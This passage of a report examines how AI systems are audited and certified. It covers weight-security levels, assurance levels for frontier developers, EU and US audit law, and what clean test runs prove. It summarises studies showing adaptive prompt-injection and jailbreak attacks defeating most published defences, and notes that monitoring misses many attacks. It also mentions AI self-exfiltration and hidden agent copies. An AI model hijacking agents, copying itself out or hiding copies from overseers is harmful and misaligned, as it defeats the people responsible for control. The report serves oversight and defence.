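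The median protects the result from extreme opinions. If G lowered the severity score from 3 to 1, the median would remain 7, whereas the average would fall from 6.4 to 6.1. This matters for catastrophic risk, where some experts consider the danger overwhelming and others consider it imaginary. But experts near the middle can change the result. If D gave 6 instead of 7 for severity, the median would drop to 6 and the control would fail. Whether a control passes can therefore depend on who is on the panel, and readers would need to see all the scores to know whether the experts agreed or, as here, split into two camps.

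### Security levels for model weights

One part of the problem is closer to ordinary security. Protecting a model's weights from theft is also a control against catastrophic misuse. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways to attack them. It also defined five security levels, according to the strength of the attacker that a developer could probably withstand:

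1. amateurs;
2. professionals looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by leading institutions with cyber capabilities, such as intelligence agencies;
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions.

Current best practice at frontier developers does not reach level 5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts a task force that is trying to change this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

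The task force published a preliminary draft of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It wrote the controls as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a widely used US government catalogue, so they should be familiar to many auditors.

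The central idea is to keep the weights in a "weight enclave", a small group of machines in one building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run there. A physical limit on the speed of outgoing data adds protection if everything else fails. Copying two terabytes of weights would take a thief about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

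An auditor could test this control by trying to send a harmless file out faster than the limit allows. The test does not require judgement about the model's intentions, and the limit would slow both a human thief and an AI system that tried to copy itself out. However, the limit also means that large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

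Other parts of the draft are less settled. It requires developers to screen outside data for poisoned material but describes reliable detection as an unsolved research problem. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help. They note that current AI chips do not meet the draft's requirements, partly because manufacturers do not design their commercial protections to withstand physical attack.

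An auditor assessing level 5 would need to enter the most restricted areas and inspect the hardware, network links and staff records. The draft lets only people with the highest of five internal clearances enter those areas unescorted, and they must go in pairs. An outside auditor would have to obtain that clearance or be escorted by someone from the company under audit.

The draft also adapts US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Under the adapted rules, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. For a developer facing the world's best spies, this amounts to self-assessment at the point where a mistake would be most damaging. A later version could have an outside body accredit the facility instead.

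Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues say this does not imply endorsement. A pilot audit against the full level would be of limited use for now, because a developer that follows today's best practice would fail it. Audits of individual controls, such as the speed limit, could start much sooner.

### AI Assurance Levels

RAND's levels grade a developer's defences, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) grade the evidence an auditor has about a developer. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, set up to promote outside audits of frontier developers. The paper's cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the two highest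 levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
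| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and computing records; any decision or process | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware inspections and unannounced visits by independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A developer can have a high assurance level and still be unsafe. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a firm's safeguards are very poor.

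Audits of the sixty-second stop would differ greatly between levels. At AAL-1, an auditor would read the shutdown procedure, interview the people in charge and largely accept the developer's word that it runs 400 copies of the agent. At AAL-2, the auditor could check records of earlier drills and ask staff whether anyone had skipped one, but might miss a team outside the sample whose agents had no stop switch. An AAL-3 auditor would see all major deployments as they happened, and so would probably notice a large undeclared group of agents unless someone had tampered with the monitoring. An AAL-4 audit should reveal even a few hidden copies at a company trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

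Only AAL-1 has been piloted so far. Brundage and colleagues say that some recent assessments of frontier systems were at this level, but concede that they would not count as audits by some other industries' standards. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels, an auditor may find honest mistakes but is less likely to find fraud.

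Giving auditors access to a developer's models makes the weights harder to protect. A level 5 developer would let as few people as possible near its models, but an AAL-3 auditor needs full access to all of them, and a spy could bribe any auditor who has it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises, divide sensitive material among themselves, or run their tests inside protected hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the last method, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

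AVERI also has ties to the assurance industry. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which owns AIUC-1, and employees of leading AI companies. Two of the paper's many contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if audits became normal. However, the proposal is stricter on independence than AIUC-1. At AAL-3, for example, the developer under audit may not pay the auditor.

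### What a certificate could honestly say

Supporters of auditable controls argue that outsiders can check very little today. A developer can promise that people will always be able to shut its systems down, but outsiders can't tell whether it has tested a shutdown switch or only written a policy. Requiring shutdown within sixty seconds forces the company to build a mechanism that can be seen to fail. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage compares audits to an independent laboratory's testing of vacuum cleaner batteries for fire risk.

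The comparison works better for some controls than for others. A laboratory can overheat a hundred batteries and expect those sold in shops to behave in much the same way. Tests of AI systems do not offer the same assurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

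Their doubts concern predictions about what a model will do. A limit on outgoing data works without such predictions, and so does a switch that cuts power to a data centre, provided the system cannot interfere with the switch. The case for auditing these controls is strong. It is much weaker for controls against goal drift, because the auditor would have to vouch for behaviour that researchers cannot yet predict.

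This creates a problem for anyone writing catastrophic risk controls. If the expert group includes only requirements with a clear measure, it may leave out the failures that worry AI safety researchers most. If it includes goal drift anyway, auditors will check only whether the developer has a procedure for it. A developer could then pass every control in the annex and still be unprepared for a danger that nobody had found a way to test for. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

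A certificate could make matters worse if people relied on it. Suppose a developer hesitates to release a model because its researchers are uneasy. The developer then receives a listing under the heading "catastrophic risk", and its directors take this as permission to release the model. The auditor certified only that a switch, a speed limit and an approval step worked on the day of the test. No audit could establish that a catastrophe will not happen, and the directors would have been better off without the certificate because it seemed to answer their researchers' doubts.

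The objection is a good reason to restrict what certificates claim, but without the audits the directors would have only the company's own promises. The Alliance could publish the result of each control separately instead of awarding a single pass for catastrophic risk. An entry that readers would be unlikely to mistake for proof of safety might read: "The developer stopped all 400 copies of version 5 within 52 seconds in each of six unannounced drills; the auditor did not check for undeclared copies." Brundage and colleagues take a similar approach in their sample conclusion for AAL-1, which begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access". They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to lapse or drop to a lower level if one changes.

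All of this depends on auditors who are willing to report a failure. According to NPR, outside evaluators have less power than the AI companies they deal with, may have conflicts of interest, and have no uniform rules to support them. In September 2026 six large technology companies promised the White House that they would work with an external auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article on that agreement, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She heads Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, that would inspect AI auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation, under standards that the government approves.

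## Which audits and certificates do governments require or accept?

Governments have started to regulate who checks AI systems, but many of the rules leave the checking to the company that sells the system. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own security. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. California will register AI auditors, but its new laws do not require any developer to hire one.

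### The AI Act's security duty

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others serve a purpose on the Act's own list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The support agent that issues refunds is probably not high-risk, but a version adapted to rank job applicants would be.

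Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It also lists attacks that the provider must guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data, tampered components from suppliers and inputs designed to make a model err. An instruction hidden in a job application would be an example of the last. The article does not specify how many such attacks a system must withstand, so technical standards will largely determine what counts as "appropriate".

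Article 43 determines who assesses the system before it goes on sale.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |

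A notified body is an assessment firm that a national authority has designated for this work. It has stronger powers than an ISO auditor. When it examines a biometric system, it can obtain the training data, and it has to run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. Its certificate for such a system lasts at most four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

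The vendor of the recruitment agent can check its own quality management and technical documentation without a notified body. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is a self-assessment, like the answers in the STAR registry, but a false one breaks the law. The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but its customers have no general right to read it.

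### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not prove compliance

If a provider builds a system to a harmonised standard, Article 40 requires the authorities to presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The authorities can still challenge the provider, but they have to show what is wrong.

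Article 42 offers a similar presumption for cybersecurity alone. It applies to systems with a certificate or statement of conformity from an official EU cybersecurity scheme, as far as that document covers the duties in Article 15. The first EU scheme, EUCC, was built for products such as chips and smart cards. A certificate for the chip inside a face recognition camera would be little evidence of whether someone had poisoned the data used to train the camera's model.

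An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives neither presumption. The standard is international, and the Commission has not listed it as a harmonised standard for the Act. Listing it would not solve the problem, because the standard lets an organisation set its own limits on harm, whereas the Act requires each high-risk system's effects on people's health, safety and fundamental rights to be acceptable. A vendor could follow its own policies in managing a recruitment agent and still sell one that breaks the law.

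The certificate can still save work, because the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, and a vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will already have written procedures and records that it can adapt.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to fit the EU AI Act, including prEN 18286 on quality management and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. They missed their 2025 deadline and published the quality management draft for comment in October 2025. They then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Following a standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the standard is finished and the Commission has listed it.

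The delay was one of the Commission's main arguments for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties start, a vendor that calls its recruitment agent "AI Act compliant" is describing its preparations to meet them.

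### Government cloud schemes

Governments also buy AI, mostly as a cloud service, and their existing rules for cloud services apply to it.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes C5, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. An accountant examines the provider's controls and signs a Type 1 or Type 2 attestation, as with SOC 2. The provider has less freedom than under SOC 2 because the C5 criteria specify in more detail what its controls must do. German law allows hospitals and health insurers to process patients' data in a cloud service only if the service has a C5 attestation or a recognised equivalent.

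In 2021 the office added AIC4, a catalogue for cloud services that use machine learning. It covers security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, and it builds on C5 for the security of the underlying service. AIC4 also leads to an accountant's report, where a buyer can read how the provider deals with attacks on its model and what the accountant found. The office wrote AIC4 before products based on large language models became common, so it had little reason to consider the questions raised by an agent with access to a payment account.

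In the United States, FedRAMP authorises cloud services for use by federal agencies. A provider normally has an independent assessor test its service against controls from NIST SP 800-53, the same catalogue that the security level 5 task force used for its draft. Agencies can reuse the assessment, but each decides for itself whether to use the service.

FedRAMP has treated AI mainly as another kind of cloud service. In August 2025 it began prioritising conversational AI services that federal employees could use every day, without adding a separate set of controls for attacks on models. An agency that buys an authorised chatbot can be fairly confident about its logins and encryption, but still has to find out how the chatbot responds to planted instructions.

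NIST is drafting "control overlays" for AI that could fill this gap. They select controls from SP 800-53 and adapt them to five situations: generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI. The overlays are guidance, so NIST will not audit anyone against them or issue certificates. They would have much more effect if FedRAMP or a large agency made one a condition of authorisation, because assessors would then have to test whether systems meet it.

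### Audits of frontier developers in the United States

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models from theft, but it does not require assessment by a notified body. In the United States, three state laws and one voluntary agreement rely more on outside auditors.

| Measure | Must a developer have an audit? | Date |
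|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if it is large enough | From 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | From 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | No, but auditors can seek official designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to have one | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

The Illinois law is the strictest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires independent audits of companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. A company that meets these criteria later has 90 days before the requirement applies. The bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York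 also have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Who may audit

In Illinois, the developer chooses the audit firm, which the state does not license or accredit. The firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

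These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but the developer still selects and pays its auditor. A developer that receives a harsh report can still hire a more lenient firm the following year. The highest assurance levels proposed for frontier audits would bar developers from paying their auditors.

California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors more closely. From 2029, only a registered auditor may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a firm needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules on independence:

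- An auditor may not assess a system, process or control that it helped to design, build or run.
- A person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the developer must wait 12 months before joining the audit.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the developer while taking part in its audit.

An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law omits this restriction, so an auditor could apply for a job with the developer immediately after giving it a favourable report.

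The ban on auditors checking their own work could affect firms that, like AIUC, both advise and test. The rule would probably not apply to AIUC-1 today, because vendors normally seek that certificate to reassure customers, not to comply with California law. The same is true of most ISO/IEC 42001 audits and SOC 2 reports.

Registration is also much weaker than accreditation. To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the state its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits against and a description of its methods. The law requires audit teams to be competent, but it does not require the state to test their competence before registering a firm. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place in the registry.

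Licensed accountants have an easier route. They must also register, but they meet the independence rules if they follow the AICPA's code of conduct, its attestation standards and California's accountancy law. The state's accountancy board investigates any who break the AI audit rules. These provisions give firms that already issue SOC 2 reports an advantage over small AI testing companies, which will have to learn the new rules.

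SB 813, which the governor signed on the same day, comes closer to accreditation. The state will designate some auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence, and to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

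Designation is optional for auditors, and developers do not have to use a designated one. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois might still prefer one that California has examined. But California has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, the same day the Illinois duty begins, so the first developers subject to that duty may have to choose their auditors before any firm has a designation.

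The White House accord leaves the choice of auditor to each company. The signatories say only that the auditor or evaluator will be independent and external, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government.

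### Developers write many of the criteria

In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, which requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

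The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The audit resembles SOC 2 in that the developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards.

When an auditor checks a developer against its own framework, a developer that promises less may get the better report. Suppose one developer promises that staff can stop every copy of a research agent within sixty seconds and that they will rehearse this every quarter. The auditor can ask for the records of four drills and report a deviation if there are only three or if one took six minutes. If a competitor promises only "appropriate means of intervention", its auditor has far less to check.

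The law limits this problem in several ways. Both frameworks are public, so critics can compare them and point out the vague one. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their frameworks. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority to do the job. But the law does not require the auditor to test a model by attacking it or to measure how long a shutdown takes.

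The first reports may also have little to cover, because Illinois law requires developers to have a framework and hire an auditor starting on the same date, 1 January 2028. Developers that already publish frameworks under California's law will have older records, but an auditor might reasonably decline to judge those records against a law that was not yet in force.

Under AB 1405, at least some audit criteria come from outside the company, because auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards that suit the system, where these exist. Auditors must also tell the state which standards they use, and the law gives those of ISO, NIST and the accountancy profession as examples. ISO/IEC 42001 could gain some official status this way, but it would guide the auditor's work, and a developer's existing certificate would not replace the audit.

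An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI safety and had the state develop both minimum and advanced standards. Legislators removed these provisions on 24 August 2026, according to a letter from BSA, a software industry group that welcomed the change. BSA still considered it premature for a single state to set up a framework for verification organisations. Its concern is understandable, because a developer facing different audit rules in a dozen states would spend a lot of money proving the same things repeatedly. The final law partly addresses this by directing the state to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept similar assessments where practicable.

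Under the White House accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the proposed controls are, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

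On 3 December 2026 the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because the auditor is due a month before the standards, it might advise on them and later judge the company against them, which California's ban on auditing one's own work is meant to prevent.

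### Who sees the results

Illinois requires the most public disclosure. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. The report, signed by the lead auditor, must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

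The developer can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. State officials also receive a redacted copy. Legislators evidently expected officials to see some unredacted copies, because the law exempts any that officials hold from public records requests. However, the audit rules do not give officials a clear right to demand one, so the state might find it hard to tell if a developer removed too much.

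The auditor sees more than either group, since the developer must give it all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the premises and forbid it to copy them or take notes. These limits make sense for files that would help someone steal a model, but if they applied to everything, an auditor would find it difficult to explain a finding a year later. California will require its registered auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years.

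AB 1405 requires auditors to write a thorough report that includes what they did not assess and where the developer denied them access. Those details would be very useful to outsiders, but the auditor only has to give the report to the developer. Under SB 813, designated organisations report to the state and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but they do not have to disclose how individual developers performed.

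The accord sends the auditor's findings to an independent committee of the company's board. The companies said they would aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027. Directors can order repairs, but they also have a duty to the company and may prefer to keep a bad report private. The federal government also developed a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Without it, a customer who hears that a model has passed this review cannot look up what the reviewers examined.

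### What a good audit is worth in law

An Illinois developer may eventually be able to meet the state's requirements by complying with federal rules instead. The state must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents for this purpose if they meet certain conditions, including incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify because, although it calls for an outside auditor, its four layers of controls do not include reporting critical incidents to the government.

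According to LegiScan, failing to comply in Illinois can lead to civil penalties, but people harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act. They would need another legal basis, and the published audit report might help them find evidence.

An early version of California's bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have worked somewhat like the presumption for harmonised standards in the AI Act. The final law gives developers much less protection, making an audit done to a recognised standard relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. If a certified agent emptied a shop's account, the developer could offer its audit report as evidence, but the shop could still show what the auditor had missed.

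## How much can audit and test evidence show about an AI system?

An auditor may miss a fault because the evidence they collected could not have revealed it. NIST's three ways to assess a control are examining it, interviewing the people responsible for it, and testing it. Examining can mean reading a policy, sampling a year of records or inspecting the settings of a live system. AI schemes also use vendors' questionnaire answers, and vendors can monitor a system while customers use it. The table shows how each kind of evidence applies to the support agent that issues refunds.

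| Evidence | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | The vendor has no defence against planted instructions and says so | The vendor reports a filter that an engineer switched off in March |
| Documents and interviews | Nobody is responsible for checking new model versions | Staff describe the check correctly but skip it in busy weeks |
| Sampled records | Staff often forget to approve refunds above 100 dollars | Two unapproved refunds among 5,000, neither of them in the sample |
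| Configuration checks | The agent's account can open every shopper's orders | The agent refunds the wrong order without exceeding its permissions |
| Adversarial tests | A planted instruction obtains a second refund | A different instruction that no tester tried |
| Continuous monitoring | Refunds triple on the night after a model update | Small fraudulent refunds that look like ordinary ones |

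A questionnaire shows only what the vendor believes or wants buyers to believe, even when a machine grades it, as in Valid-AI-ted. Documents and interviews add detail, but mostly about what should happen. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that restricting what auditors see can limit their assurance to "policy intent rather than effectiveness".

Sampled records show what happened, and they are good at exposing frequent failures. If staff skip approval for 10 per cent of changes to the agent's instructions, a random sample of 25 changes will include at least one unapproved change 93 per cent of the time. If they skip it for only 1 per cent, the sample will miss the problem 78 per cent of the time. That risk may be acceptable for paperwork, but a single unapproved change to the instructions could give everyone access to the refund tool.

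A configuration check can sometimes prove more than a test. If the payment service rejects refunds above 1,000 dollars a day, the limit applies to every conversation, including those no tester has imagined, as long as nobody changes the setting or gives the agent another way to pay. Tests are still necessary because people only set limits on dangers they have thought of.

### What 2,000 clean conversations show

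Suppose a tester holds 2,000 conversations with the support agent and finds no wrong refund. The agent may still have a rare fault that did not come up. If it fails in a share p of conversations, the probability that 2,000 independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The tester finds the highest failure rate that is still plausible by setting this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

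When a test produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate above which fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean. The "rule of three" closely approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.

If the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15 per cent, an agent that handles 100,000 such conversations a month could fail about 150 times. It may also never fail, and the test cannot distinguish between these two cases. To lower the bound to one failure a month, the tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, cites a 1993 result that showing very small failure probabilities by testing takes very many trials.

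The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. If the tester wrote 20 complaints and reworded each one 100 times, the agent may handle all versions of a complaint the same way. In the worst case, the test then contains only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 14 per cent. The tester must also recognise every failure, which is harder for a slightly misleading answer than for a wrong payment.

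Companies often report a clean result as a percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests of the company's most capable widely released model. In one test, which OpenAI built after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for its predecessor. The improvement is large, but how much risk could remain depends on the number of cases tested. Zero failures in 50 cases would put an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the true failure rate, while zero in 5,000 would lower that bound to 0.06 per cent. OpenAI notes in the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

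### Attackers choose their inputs

The bound of 0.15 per cent applies to conversations that arrive in roughly the same mix as those in the test. It does not cover attackers, who choose their words deliberately. Suppose one complaint in ten million contains wording that fools the agent. The tester will almost certainly never come across it, and honest shoppers will hardly ever type it, but an attacker who finds it can make the agent fail in every conversation.

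Many tests of defences reuse a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the defence responds, changes the attack and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. For two defences that try to keep the model's attention on the user's real request, the rate rose from as low as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to above 95 per cent with adaptive ones.

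Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so these figures describe a determined attacker and not a shopper who tries a trick once. But later studies found similar gaps:

- In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), fixed attacks compromised one web agent 15.9 per cent of the time when a defence called SnapGuard protected it. Adaptive attacks raised this to 80.6 per cent.
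- *BrowseSafe++* (2026) examined a filter that checks web pages before an agent reads them. The filter blocked 94.53 per cent of the original malicious pages, yet adaptive attackers with up to 64 attempts succeeded on 84.18 per cent of tasks. Without the filter they succeeded on 93.55 per cent.

A vendor could truthfully report that its filter blocks almost 95 per cent of attacks and still have an agent that most persistent attackers can hijack.

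Defences outside the model may resist attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls without relying on the model to spot an attack. The standard attack succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and the adaptive one 2.6 per cent. The experiment used only one adaptive attack, written by hand, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Still, the result supports using safeguards like the daily refund limit.

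The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts in an automated test of instructions planted in outside content, up from 96.23 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. An attacker who learns from failures would probably need fewer attempts. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also publishes results by number of attempts, counting the model as successful only if it resists all of them. That kind of measure is much more useful to a shop assessing its refund agent than a rate per attempt.

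### When the system changes after the audit

A test result applies to the combination of model, standing instructions and tools that the tester used. The vendor knows when it adds a tool or changes the instructions, for example by telling the agent to be more generous to loyal customers, but it may not know when the developer changes the model.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all. Models from five providers decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, the providers had retired two of its four models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its biases had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities was about four fifths as large as before, and its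 preference for founders with French names had apparently disappeared.

No individual effect passed Facchini's strictest statistical test, so the evidence for the overall change is stronger than the evidence for any single part of it. Facchini also could not determine whether the provider had replaced the model or only changed how it ran. The audit was about bias, but a refund agent's resistance to planted instructions could change in the same way while the model name on the vendor's bill stayed the same.

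Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers tracked the probabilities each model gave to a single piece of text and identified 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers.

An update with a narrow purpose can have side effects. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a medical update changed whether a model refused or answered 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of 720 unsafe requests, or about 10 to 15 of them. Control updates with almost no effect changed 0.3 to 1.0 per cent, so some of these changes were noise. The other changes would still matter to a vendor whose earlier test had found no failures.

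*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the audit conclusions whose conditions it affects. If the developer replaces the model, for example, the results on how the agent responds to complaints need new evidence. The vendor's refund limit and staff training remain as the auditor found them, and the tester can reuse the same attacks and scoring rules.

### Retesting and monitoring

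Vendors can retest on a schedule, retest after each change, or monitor the agent in use. Each method deals with a different weakness.

Scheduled tests, such as AIUC-1's quarterly ones, do not depend on anyone noticing a change. They can also include attacks that criminals have invented since the last test, which matters even if the agent has stayed the same. However, a change can go untested for months. If the developer changes the model on 10 January and the next test is on 1 April, the support agent will have about 270,000 conversations before it is tested again.

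Retesting whenever the system changes removes most of that delay. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets safety and performance standards. A gate works well for changes the vendor makes itself, but for the developer's changes, the vendor needs advance warning and the option of keeping the old version in the meantime. Providers do not guarantee either. Facchini found that they promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one model to its successor under the old name. Facchini therefore recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it.

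Monitoring can reveal unannounced changes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing current activity with a trusted baseline and flagging sudden shifts in what users ask for. But alarms usually come after some harm has occurred, and only harm that looks unusual triggers them. In *BrowseSafe++*, 194 successful attacks made the agent change something, such as data or settings, and in 182 of those the agent also finished the user's legitimate task. Users whose tasks were finished have little reason to report a problem, so a vendor that monitors only complaints and completed tasks would miss most such attacks.

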